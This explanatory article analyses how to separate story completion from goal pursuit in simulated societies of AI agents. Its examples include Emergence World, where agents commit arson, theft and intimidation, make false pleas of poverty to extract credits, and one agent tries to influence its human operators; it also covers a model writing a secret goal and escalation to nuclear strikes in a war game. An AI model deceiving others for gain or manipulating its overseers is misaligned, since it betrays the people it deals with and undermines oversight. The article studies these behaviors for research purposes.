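# Telling story-driven behavior from goal-directed behavior in simulations of AI agents

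## Three explanations for dramatic behavior in a simulated society

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools and reading the results. Since 2023, researchers and companies have put groups of these agents into sandboxes (closed or partly closed simulated environments, such as a town, a business or a social network) and let them run for hours or days with little human direction. Much of what the agents do is routine, such as cooking, trading, chatting and holding meetings. But agents have also rebelled and fallen in love, and in a 2026 simulation of a town, agents committed arson and one voted for its own deletion.

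People disagree about what causes such episodes. A model trained on human writing may simply have continued a familiar kind of story, or the agent may have had a goal that arson helped it achieve. The two explanations predict different behavior elsewhere. If the agent was continuing a story, a less dramatic prompt should prevent the fire, and the episode reveals little about how the model would behave in routine office work. If it burned the building to achieve a goal, a less dramatic prompt with the same incentives will change nothing, and the model could act similarly wherever doing so serves its goals.

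### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program repeatedly draws a token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two further steps that let a person talk with the model. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and a prompt at the top, like the opening of a script, introduces the dialogue and describes the part the model will play.

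An agent also has tools, which are commands listed in its prompt for actions such as walking to the bakery, sending a message or casting a vote. When the model writes a command in the right format, the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives the model another turn. The model therefore produces a command to set fire to the town hall the same way it produces a remark about the town hall, by continuing the text. After enough turns, the text becomes too long for the model to read at once, so long-running agents have a memory, a store of past events from which the program picks a few to put back into the prompt each time.

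The loop lets early sentences keep affecting what an agent does. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, gives the example of an agent playing a villager who is asked what it is eating. The agent may answer "a bagel" when it has no food. That answer then goes into later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food because, according to its record, it already has some. A sentence about a feud or a betrayal enters the record the same way.

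The text can turn dramatic because the model learned its probabilities from human writing. Shanahan and colleagues point out that much of this writing consists of novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles, which give the model characters and plots to draw on. A conversation that resembles a love triangle tends to bring out the rejected lover, and one in which somebody threatens an AI system tends to bring out the machine that attacks humans to protect itself, because that happens in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. A genre cue is wording in a prompt, role, name or tool description that suggests a familiar kind of story. A narrative arc is a familiar sequence of events, such as betrayal followed by revenge or guilt followed by sacrifice. For example, telling an agent that it is the last honest sheriff in a dying town supplies a genre cue for a narrative arc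 that ends in a showdown.

The best-known early agent society is Smallville, a sandbox town in the style of the game The Sims. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated it with twenty-five agents, each described in a paragraph that gave an occupation and some relationships. Each agent's memory stored its experiences in plain English and retrieved them by relevance, recency and importance. The model used these memories to draw general conclusions and plan the agent's day. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days of game time, the agents passed on invitations, asked one another out and arrived at the party on time. In a footnote, the researchers compare their agents to animated Disney characters and disclaim any genuine agency. The following year, Altera ran similar simulations in the block-building game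 Minecraft, with groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. These agents took up trades, voted on a tax law and spread a parody religion, Pastafarianism. Altera conceded that its agents could not show democracy or money emerging from scratch, because the underlying models had learned from existing human knowledge.

### Story completion, outcome pursuit and characters with goals

Suppose an agent in a simulated town sets fire to the town hall. One explanation is story completion, in which the model writes the fire because the transcript so far reads like the kind of text in which a fire comes next. For example, the council may have humiliated the agent, leaving a story of humiliation and revenge half finished. This explanation doesn't require any goal of destroying the town hall. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical pure case, in which a model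 writes its helpful assistant into a plot like that of *Breaking Bad*, whose hero gradually becomes corrupt. The assistant's corruption would then come from the plot, not from any plan of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Another explanation is outcome pursuit. Goal-directed behavior serves an outcome, so it changes when the outcome's value changes or when the action becomes more or less likely to achieve it. If the agent wants to burn the town hall because the record of its debts is kept there, the agent should lose interest on learning that the bank has a second copy. Marks and colleagues use a similar rough notion of agency, in which an agent has preferences about future states, reasons about consequences, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers.

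The behavior may also be both story-driven and goal-directed, if the model is playing a character who has goals and pursues them competently.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers on AI safety in the 2010s mostly imagined three kinds of machine: agents that pursue a goal without further direction, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer known as Janus argued that language models are simulators rather than any of these. On this account, the model supplies the rules by which a text unfolds, much as physics does for the world, and the characters in the text (the simulacra) may have goals that the simulator lacks.

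Shanahan and colleagues combined this vocabulary with the plainer idea of role play. They add that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, and has it reveal the answer. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never chose one at the start. A character's motive may not be fixed in advance either, which is a reason for caution when an agent explains afterward why it started a fire.

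Marks and colleagues extend this explanation to commercial AI systems. In their persona selection model, training on human text teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. A persona is the character a model is speaking and acting as, whether that is the default Assistant or a villager or shopkeeper assigned by a sandbox. As part of their evidence, they ran a small experiment in which they started a line of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish it. The model completed the line with the goal of making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's goal in writing about AI risk. They think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips, which suggests that the model was writing an AI character with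 a secret goal and used the familiar one.

Behavior can be both story-driven and goal-directed, because a model can play a character who has goals. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to play a dishonest car dealer. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to A about the age and tell the truth about the mileage, and do the reverse with B. The whole performance comes from a story, but the model also chooses its lies according to what each buyer doesn't know, as goal-directed behavior requires. Proving that the prompt's wording produced the dealer would therefore not show that the lies were aimless. Nor could we conclude, from lies that tracked each buyer's ignorance, that the model cheats people when it plays other characters.

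Calling the behavior role play doesn't make it harmless. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent's role-played actions have real consequences once it can send email or access a bank account. An agent playing a thief, for example, could cause someone to lose real money.

Researchers disagree about how far the character picture applies. Shanahan and colleagues confined their argument to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and said it was unclear how further training would affect it. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral engine, and all goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other, it has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might learn to switch personas to keep users engaged, so that the system as a whole pursues an aim that none of its characters has.

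One of their experiments fits poorly with the strictest form of the neutral-engine view. They wrote a message in which a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants, its base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views can accommodate this result, and they seem right, but it does mean that a model's standing preferences can affect a whole scene and not just one character's lines.

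### Plain instruction-following

Another possible explanation is that somebody told the agent to do it. In one *Project Sid* experiment, thirty agents with identical personalities and the goal of building an efficient village sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and so on. Altera then changed only the text of the community goal. Scouts and strategists appeared when it asked for a martial society, and curators and collectors when it asked for an artistic one. The spread of Pastafarianism began with twenty priests whose prompts gave them a strong motive to convert others. In the tax experiment, agents paid about 20% of their belongings when the constitution demanded 20%, and about 9% in a run where an amendment had cut the rate to between 5 and 10%. These results are interesting as examples of coordination, but they are weak evidence of what agents want.

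What an act reveals about an agent depends on whether someone asked for it. A model trained to insert insecure code into its answers to ordinary requests can become broadly malicious, and may express a wish to harm humans. This broader malice does not appear when the model is trained on the same code with prompts that openly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues, who discuss this case, liken the first model to a child praised for bullying and the second to a child praised for playing the bully in a school play.

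An order can be hard to tell from a genre cue. "Burn down the town hall" is an order, and "the town has wronged you for years" is a cue, but "you are an arsonist" is a bit of both. The practical test is to remove the sentence and see whether the behavior continues.

### Story effect and payoff effect

Two quantities make the comparison exact. Take some action, such as theft or arson, and prepare two versions of the story and two versions of the payoffs, meaning what the action gains or costs the agent. Then:

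story effect = P(action | story 1, payoffs fixed) − P(action | story 0, payoffs fixed)

payoff effect = P(action | payoffs 1, story fixed) − P(action | payoffs 0, story fixed)

Both are differences between probabilities, so they range from −1 to 1, and estimating them takes many runs of each version. A model samples its words at random, so the same opening can lead to a fire in one run and none in the next. Researchers seldom repeat large simulations that often. Altera's findings on religion, for example, come from one run with 500 agents.

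If story completion is the right explanation, changing the story should change the rate of the action a lot, and changing the payoffs should hardly affect it. When both change, the rate should follow the story. If the agent is pursuing outcomes, new names and scenery should make no difference as long as it still understands what it stands to gain, and when both change, the rate should follow the payoffs. If the agent is playing a character with goals, the story should matter because a new story brings in a new character, and the payoffs should matter only in stories whose character wants what is on offer. If the agent is following instructions, neither change should have much effect unless it happens to add or remove an instruction.

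In a hypothetical experiment, an agent has access to a firm's accounts and a command that transfers money. In the heist version, the agent is a safecracker on one last job, and the money is in a vault. In the bookkeeping version, it reconciles ledgers for a wholesaler, and the money is in an unclaimed balance. The command, the amount and the chance of discovery are the same in both. In half the runs, the agent keeps whatever it takes. In the other half, it knows that the bank will reverse every transfer at midnight, so it gains nothing by taking the money. The figures below are invented and show thefts per 100 runs under each explanation.

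| Explanation | Heist, keeps the money | Heist, money goes back | Bookkeeping, keeps the money | Bookkeeping, money goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion | 80 | 78 | 6 | 5 |
| Outcome pursuit | 62 | 4 | 60 | 5 |
| Character with goals | 80 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction-following (both prompts order the transfer) | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Under story completion, the story effect is 0.74 when the agent keeps the money and 0.73 when it does not, while the payoff effect never exceeds 0.02. The safecracker agent cracks the safe because that is what happens in a heist, whether or not it keeps the money. Under outcome pursuit, the payoff effect is 0.58 in the heist setting and 0.55 in the ledger setting, and the story effect is about zero.

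Researchers are most likely to disagree about the row for a character with goals. One who runs only the heist and varies the payoffs finds a payoff effect of 0.65 and concludes that the agent pursues outcomes. Another who always lets the agent keep the money and varies only the story finds a story effect of 0.75 and concludes that the agent was only following the story. Both measurements are correct, but neither researcher has seen that the payoff effect falls to 0.01 in the bookkeeping version, because the safecracker wants money and the bookkeeper does not want to steal. This pattern is visible only when all four cells are compared. It isn't visible in the averages, where a story effect of 0.43 and a payoff effect of 0.33 look like a vague mixture of the two causes.

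The explanations differ most when the story and the payoffs change in opposite directions, as when a heist in which the money is returned is replaced by bookkeeping in which the agent keeps it. Theft then falls from 78 to 6 under story completion and rises from 4 to 60 under outcome pursuit. Under the third explanation, a character with goals, theft is uncommon in both versions because neither combines a thief with money the agent can keep.

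The biggest difficulty in real experiments is keeping the payoffs fixed when the story changes. A heist story suggests that the user wants an entertaining theft and that nobody will get hurt, while the bookkeeping version suggests a real firm with real creditors. An agent that cares about pleasing its user or avoiding harm therefore faces different payoffs in the two versions, even if the sums of money match. Its story effect would be large even though it was pursuing an outcome all along, so a story effect alone does not prove that a model is merely completing a story. The experimenter also has to match what the two versions imply about the user's wishes and about who bears the loss, which is hard to do without making the story less dramatic.

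An agent may also be pursuing a goal even when changing the payoff has no effect on its behavior. It may have missed or misunderstood the sentence about midnight reversals, or it may want something the experimenter never varied, such as finishing the job. Formal tests of goal-directedness try to deal with this problem. Long simulations are also harder to interpret because the agents write most of the text themselves. By the tenth day, an agent's persona may have drifted, and the story in its memory may differ greatly from the one in its opening prompt. Comparing opening prompts still validly measures their effect over the whole run, but it cannot identify which later sentence led an agent to commit arson.

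### Star Wars in a war game

An early experiment shows how easily the prose in a transcript can mislead. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents play nations named after colors over fourteen simulated days. Each day, every agent wrote out private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade deals and peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models, with one model playing all eight nations in each run. GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most extreme. When no conflict was under way at the start, about 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, compared with none of GPT-4's.

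At one point GPT-4-Base, playing Orange, filled in its private reasoning with the opening text of *Star Wars*, from "It is a period of civil war" to the description of the Death Star. The text is a clear case of story completion, since a prompt about rival powers is a strong genre cue and the model continued it with one of the genre's best-known openings. But the moves it chose alongside that text were a defense cooperation agreement with Blue and an offer of formal peace negotiations. The rebels in the film do not open peace talks, so if the story had determined the moves as well as the reasoning, an attack would have been the natural choice.

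In other entries, too, the stated reasoning doesn't explain the actions. One agent gave its reasoning as "blahblah blahblah blah", then built up its military and sent Purple a friendly message. Rivera and colleagues list the model's stated reasons for nuclear attacks, but warn that these probably don't accurately reflect why it made its choices.

The warning also applies to sober explanations. GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple by the need to neutralize a nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance. That sounds like pursuing an outcome, but it also sounds like much of the writing about nuclear strategy, which is a genre of its own. Rivera and colleagues offer the untested hypothesis that models escalate partly because scholars of international relations have written much more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

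The experiment also included reruns with seven altered prompts on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. One told the agents that a nuclear strike on their nation would permanently shut them down, one said that everything was only a simulation, and one removed the nations' goals. None of the seven significantly changed any model's average escalation score, though removing the goals significantly reduced GPT-3.5's share of violent and nuclear actions, and the simulation wording may have done so too. Each prompt was run only ten times, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The changes also mix story with payoff. For example, the threat of permanent shutdown raises the stakes, but it is also a familiar idea from science fiction. GPT-4-Base, the model that quoted *Star Wars*, was not included in the reruns, so they provide no evidence of how story or payoff affected its behavior.

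## A virtual town with arson and a vote for self-deletion

Emergence World is a virtual town where agents have more than 120 tools, compared with the 27 moves available to agents in the war game. Over two weeks, the agents in the town used these tools to write laws, rob one another and set buildings on fire, and one voted for its own deletion.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each planned to run for 15 days. The researchers work at Emergence AI, the New York company that built it. Every copy had the same map, rules, starting resources and ten characters, but the copies differed in the models that ran the characters. One town ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, mixed town, three characters ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude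 and two on GPT-5-mini.

The town has more than forty locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and it follows New York's clock and weather. Agents can read live news and search the internet. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. To recharge, an agent has to be at home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Everyone starts with three credits and can get more by asking a neighbor for a gift, stealing, or winning a grant that the other agents award by vote. Agents can also propose laws, which take effect if they win 70% of the vote and can do anything from taxing idleness to deleting a resident.

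### Crimes, deaths and votes

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. The vote counts come from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* by Tyl (2026), who read them off the company's charts. Tyl builds similar simulations as a hobby and wrote one of the more careful accounts of this one.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Votes cast | Proposals | Votes in favor |
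|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 161 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 35 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | none cast |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 178 | 59 | 63% |

The Claude town was orderly. Its agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, added 32 articles to the constitution over the whole run, and almost never voted against anything. The Grok town had its first fistfight within hours, and all ten agents were dead in about four days. Hardly any of the GPT-5-mini agents broke the law, but they neglected to keep their energy up, and all of them died within a week. The Gemini agents all survived, but crime in their town rose steadily through the end of the run.

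Some of these numbers are unreliable. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, a figure Desmarais repeated for Euronews in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. But the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237. Different definitions of crime may explain part of the gap. The public repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists intimidation as a crime, while the paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arsons. Yet the paper's breakdown includes a threat by one of the Claude agents, so it doesn't strictly follow that definition either. The towns rank in the same order with either total. Arson counts for individual agents are less reliable, because the paper gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another.

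The figures for each town come from a single run. The company ran each configuration several times and reports that the broad outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. It gives no range, so we can't tell how far Gemini's other totals were from 683 or how many days the Grok town lasted in other runs.

### The prompt as a script

Each agent receives a long prompt at the start of every turn, and Akkil and colleagues print the full template. Much of it reads like notes for actors. For example, the prompt describes arson as an extreme criminal act and includes the instruction to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

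The sentence is a very plain genre cue. It addresses the agent as a character and makes a state of mind the condition for burning down a building. It gives no practical reason to commit arson, but it serves as a stage direction for an agent playing someone with a grudge.

Several of the agents' roles also encourage conflict or risk-taking. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is meant to make agents disagree, and its description lists "physical confrontations" among its methods. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, should take what it can and trade, expose or "weaponize" what it learns. Flora, the resource strategist, controls the flow of credits and may use its own credits to destabilize rivals. Mira, the behavior analyst, runs social experiments on the other residents, and Kade, the risk researcher, takes risks that others avoid. Lovely, the community anchor, has the role that most clearly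 calls for restraint, which is to ask "should we?" when the others rush ahead.

The simulation also rewards some of the dramatic behavior. Besides energy, agents have a need called Influence, which falls over time. They can restore it by getting a law passed, publishing a good blog post, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts. The prompt's examples of such acts are punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging. Because agents have a stated incentive to punch, a punch in this town is a poor test of whether an agent is completing a story.

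Other passages encourage action of any kind. A section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION" warns that agents who only talk and watch will lose energy and influence faster. It also urges them to hug, kiss and flirt, on the grounds that physical acts are more memorable than words. The town's founding constitution treats speech as secondary and counts only changes to the state of the world as action, a definition that includes setting fire to the pier.

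At the end of each day, a system agent invisible to the residents writes a newspaper covering the town's conflicts, relationships and political decisions. If residents read it, they see their own quarrels presented as a story.

The agents are also given some explicit prohibitions. Right after listing punches as a source of Influence, the prompt states that physical violence is criminal. It describes stealing as illegal, risky and bad for relationships, and the descriptions of the punching, stealing and arson tools each repeat that the act is against the law. A model that took these statements as orders could easily tell that it should not commit the crimes. But each prohibition appears next to an explanation of how to commit the crime, and sometimes of what the agent gains from it. Akkil and colleagues included the tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas.

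The rules also prohibit less than the paper's summary suggests. Akkil and colleagues say that every agent received prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, partly through the constitution. The five founding articles, as printed, forbid none of these. The prompt template doesn't ban lying either, which matters for a finding about the Claude town discussed below.

Another line of the template complicates the comparison between towns. It reads "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name, so the text differed slightly across the five worlds. Names like Grok and Claude carry associations because people have written a great deal about how these systems behave. Tyl quotes a Reddit user who summed up the Grok town, with its burning police station and dead residents, as "On-brand." A language model may also have learned to associate a character with Grok, and may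 play it when told that it is Grok. The effect could be tiny, but the design gives no way to measure it because no town ran on one model under another's name.

### The same roles with different models

In the opening hours of two towns, the models used the same material very differently. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back, talking about knocking "the complacency out". Anchor's role description calls complacency the enemy. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor, complaining of stagnant pitches and tax evaders, and then stole Anchor's credits. Flora's role is to build an economy that punishes inaction with measures that include taxes and penalties.

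In the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inaction on the first day, and Anchor proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable. Both proposals passed. Claude had evidently based these bills on the same phrases from the script that led Grok to commit a mugging.

The cues in the prompt can't explain the crimes by themselves. Claude agents received nearly the same prompt as Gemini agents but committed no crimes in 15 days, while the Gemini agents committed 683. GPT-5-mini agents also received it, and they mostly held meetings until they starved.

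The same comparison counts equally against an explanation based on payoffs alone, since a punch restored Influence and a theft brought in credits in every town. The experiment changed the model while holding the story and the payoffs fixed, so it cannot measure the effect of either. It does show that the model matters a great deal, given this prompt. Claude may be less willing to play a criminal, or it may read "this is illegal" as an order where Gemini reads it as part of the setting. Claude agents may also have been pursuing Influence like the other agents and found that passing laws was a reliable way to get it, in a town where 98% of votes were in favor. Each of these explanations predicts zero crimes.

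Flora, Mira and Anchor all ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Anchor had by far the most belligerent job description but committed only 3 crimes, while Flora committed 114 and Mira 102. Anchor took fewer actions than the other two, but its crime rate was also much lower, at 0.6% of actions against 3.1% for Mira and 7.8% for Flora. With only one agent per role, this comparison is suggestive at best, but it counts against the idea that the model simply acted out the most aggressively worded role.

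Another reason to be careful about reading these totals as a measure of each model's character is that the agents' actions shape their later prompts. After Blackbox and Anchor traded punches, each had a record of the fight in memory and a rival on its list of relationships, which the prompt displays under headings such as "Tensions". The Claude agents began their second day with a list of allies and a dozen new laws. A small difference in the first hour could grow into a large one by the end of the week, and Akkil and colleagues observed this within the runs. Because the ten agents in a town share a history, they are closer to one observation than to ten.

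### Grok and Claude in mixed company

The mixed town was meant to show how a model's agents behave among agents run by other models. Grok's agents changed the most. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in Grok's own town but only 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell slightly, from 5.3% to 4.2%, and GPT-5-mini's hardly changed.

Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop in crime among the Grok agents to the restraining influence of a law-abiding majority. They may be right, and that would be a serious problem for any account on which Grok agents commit crimes because Grok wants to, whatever its surroundings. But the explanation does not entirely fit the facts of the town. Two paragraphs later, they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research amid a "high-violation majority". Most of the ten agents committed few crimes or none, but the two who committed most of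 the crimes had set fire to a large part of the town.

Part of the drop in Grok's crime may come from the roles it was given. Grok played everyone in the Grok town, but in the mixed town it played only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. Gemini took over Anchor and Flora, who had been heavily involved in the Grok town's first brawl. Blackbox, who kept the role with the talk of weaponizing information, committed 9 of Grok's 10 crimes. Comparing each role with itself across the towns would help separate the effect of casting from the effect of company. The paper does this for Kade, who broke the law in 3.6% of its actions when Grok played it and 0.07% when Claude did. That comparison is evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't show how Grok responds to better company.

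Retaliation could also have contributed. When Grok's Blackbox punched Grok's Anchor, Anchor punched back, and each blow made the next more likely. An agent that complains at the police station instead of hitting back ends the exchange. This would lower the crime rate whether the agents hit back because that is how brawls usually go or because they were trying to deter the next attack.

Claude agents, by contrast, committed slightly more violations in the mixed town, all in one quarrel. Kade, running on Claude, had taken 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without a violation. In the mixed town, its neighbor Flora began burning buildings on the fourth day, and by the tenth had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade then confronted Flora with a list of the fires, ending with "And I'm still here", and tried twice to steal Flora's credits. The confrontation, which the paper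 classifies as intimidation, and the attempted thefts were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent, had none and spent some of its time building a brick monument to the agents who had died.

Akkil and colleagues treat the episode as an example of normative drift, in which an agent comes to follow the norms of the population around it. Emergence AI went further, writing that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in mixed populations, and Tyl compares Claude to a model student who picks up the habits of a bad crowd. Three acts by one agent against one arsonist seem too little evidence for these claims. If Kade had picked up the town's habits, we would expect it to rob bystanders as well. The comparison with Kade's clean record at home is also weaker than it looks. An agent that commits crimes at a constant rate of 3 in 4,122 actions would commit none in 1,826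 actions about 26% of the time. If the three acts count as a single quarrel, the chance rises to about 64%. The clean record of all ten Claude agents in their own town is better evidence that the surrounding population mattered, but nobody there burned down anyone's house, so the agents may have had the same disposition to retaliate and nothing to provoke it.

Kade may have been following a story or pursuing a goal. The speech sounds like a scene from a western, and revenge for a burned homestead is a familiar plot. But Kade also had something to gain. Agents can recharge only at home and only with credits, a burning building keeps everyone out for four hours, and a successful theft takes up to ten credits. Robbing Flora, the arsonist, could pay for Kade's next recharge and leave Flora with less to live on. Emptying Flora's account and telling Kade would have tested which it was. If the thefts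 were part of a revenge plot, Kade might well have tried to rob Flora anyway.

### Arson and false pleas of poverty

Arson is more revealing than punches or thefts because, unlike them, it doesn't seem to have earned the agents anything. The prompt lists several ways to restore Influence, but arson isn't one of them. In the published table of tools, arson has no effect on credits or energy, and its only listed side effect is destroying the building. If it had no other effects, the mixed town's dozens of fires look much more like story completion than the pursuit of a reward.

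That explanation may be incomplete. A fire could help an agent indirectly, by keeping a rival from recharging at home or by closing the town hall for four hours before a vote. Flora twice chose Kade's home as a target, which at least raises this possibility. The timing and targets of the fires would help show whether agents set them to gain an advantage. If an agent burned the town hall mainly when it was about to lose a vote there, that would suggest it was pursuing a goal. Story-driven behavior would be more likely if fires followed insults or breakups regardless of what was at stake.

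The engine that runs the town might also have awarded Influence for arson without telling the agents. The public code doesn't show whether it did. Emergence AI has released the agents' profiles, the tool catalog and documents on the economy and the system's design, but the repository's front page lists no source code for the engine. In June 2026 the page still described the full record of tool calls as coming soon. In any case, an undisclosed reward would have mattered only to an agent that had set a fire and noticed the result.

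The misconduct in the Claude town was of the opposite kind, undramatic and potentially profitable. An agent would tell one neighbor after another that it had zero credits and would soon shut down, and ask each for one credit, while the town's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such false pleas in the Claude town, which had no crimes, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. The lies got less attention than the crime figures. Angelo's (2026) account for *Fortune*, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes Claude's town as stable and free of crime and doesn't mention the lies.

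To get these numbers, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flag deception in all 70,489 actions from the five towns, then checked every flag against the ledger and the other logs. The first pass was unreliable. Only 12 of 28 flags held up in the mixed town, and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. The classifier had marked agents as liars for truthfully reporting that somebody had robbed them or burned a building, presumably because the reports sounded like accusations in a feud. In the Claude town, the team excluded 11 further flags because they came from announced experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether anyone would check them.

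The count of 18 pleas overstates the number of separate lies, because one lie sent to five neighbors counts as five. All 29 of the Claude town's flags came from about six episodes, and the first did not appear until the tenth day of logs. The Claude town also had ten agents talking for the entire run, so they had more chances to lie than agents in a town that died out in four days.

Even so, the false pleas are the behavior in the Claude town that best fits outcome pursuit. The agents lied about being in need, the one thing that would move a neighbor to pay, and they lied to agents who could pay. The prompt displays an agent's balance at every turn, so an honest mistake is unlikely. But a story could also explain the pleas, since a dying beggar with hidden money is a stock character. The audit established that the pleas were false but didn't report how much they brought in. If the agents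 had kept begging after learning that gifts were impossible, we would have to reconsider whether they were pursuing an outcome.

The prompt called punching, stealing and arson illegal, and Claude agents did none of them. It didn't forbid lying, and some of them made false pleas. The agents may have followed the rules and looked for advantage in whatever the rules didn't forbid. Or they may have been playing a helpful, civic-minded assistant, a persona compatible with swindling someone by polite message but not with punching them. Researchers could test between these explanations by adding a ban on false statements to the prompt and counting the lies again.

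In most towns, agents talked about corruption far more than they carried it out. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and 5 offers of bribes. When Akkil and colleagues compared such offers with the ledger and voting records, they could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes across all five towns. Usually the promised payment never arrived, the recipient voted the other way, or somebody returned the money. An agent that wanted the vote would have had good reason to follow through, whereas one playing a crooked politician could stop after the offer, since making it was enough to play the part. But incompetent agents would leave the same record, as would agents that hoped to get the vote and keep the money.

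### Mira and Flora

Most of the press coverage went to Mira and Flora. According to Tyl, the two agents declared themselves a couple and stayed together for several days while taking part in the town's government. They grew disillusioned as that government broke down, then set fire to the town hall, the pier and an office tower. The other residents drafted a proposal to remove Mira and put it to a vote, and Mira voted in favor. Emergence AI says Mira's vote was decisive and quotes Mira's diary, where Mira described it as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira's last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive". Verdict quotes the company's description of the vote as the "first recorded instance" of an AI agent choosing to end its own existence.

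The published results don't fit the accounts by Tyl and an AI governance newsletter, also titled *Emergence World*, that place Mira's deletion in the Gemini town. All ten agents in that town were alive at the end of the run, and no town ever added a resident who could have replaced her.

The mixed town fits much better. Seven of its agents died. Flora and Mira both ran on Gemini there, which would explain why the story was attached to the Gemini town. They set 28 and 25 of the town's 55 fires, according to the paper's breakdown. (Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 56 for Flora alone, one more than the breakdown's total for the entire town.) On the published evidence, the story almost certainly comes from the mixed town. However, the company's announcement doesn't identify the town, and the episode could have come from a different run of the Gemini town, since the company ran each configuration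 more than once.

The interpretation of the romance and the fires depends on which town they happened in. In a town of only Gemini agents, they would be something Gemini agents did on their own. But this couple lived in the mixed town, among Claude agents who published statistics and Grok agents who traded secrets. Flora kept burning down the home of one neighbor, Kade, and the residents who voted to remove Mira had practical reasons to do so.

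Tyl says that the romance arose without any instruction. Nobody told Mira to love Flora, but the prompt told every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, promised Influence for doing so, and asked agents who felt strongly about someone to show it physically. The software also let agents label each other as romantic partners. With ten agents under those instructions for two weeks, a couple was likely to form.

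The fires and the vote more closely resemble a story, and they are the strongest case of story completion in the five towns. Journalists called the pair the AI Bonnie and Clyde, and the nickname came easily because the plot of outlaw lovers who turn on a corrupt town, then part when one accepts death, is familiar. An arson tool readily suggests a character driven to destruction, and Mira's diary reads like a final chapter.

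If Mira's vote for its own deletion was goal-directed, the goal can't have been credits or Influence, because deletion would end its chances of getting anything more in the town. Mira could have valued acting on its stated principles more than continuing to exist, and it wrote roughly that in its diary. But the model that cast the vote also wrote this explanation, as part of the same text, and a good writer would supply it for the scene whether or not that value had guided the choice.

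More mundane factors also contributed to the vote. The constitution required agents to vote and treated silence as a breach of civic duty, so Mira could not abstain without breaking the rules. Voting in favor was also common, at 63% of all votes in the mixed town, although few proposals concerned the voter's own removal. We also don't know what Mira took deletion to mean. Its farewell to Flora suggests that it expected the two of them to meet again in an archive, so deletion may have seemed like a small loss. It would have been useful to tell Mira beforehand, in flat administrative language, that deletion would permanently erase its memories, and see whether its vote changed.

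Emergence AI also highlighted that Mira had started to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, posting messages on the town billboard to test whether the messages could influence the people watching. The company presents this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that nobody had explicitly programmed. However, Mira's job description was to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread strategic information to influence behavior. The prompt opened by telling Mira that it was an AI agent in a place called Emergence World, and closed by promising secrets "in Emergence World and beyond". Mira took some initiative in extending the experiments from the residents to the operators, but the prompt had already supplied the method and a hint that there was someone outside the simulation.

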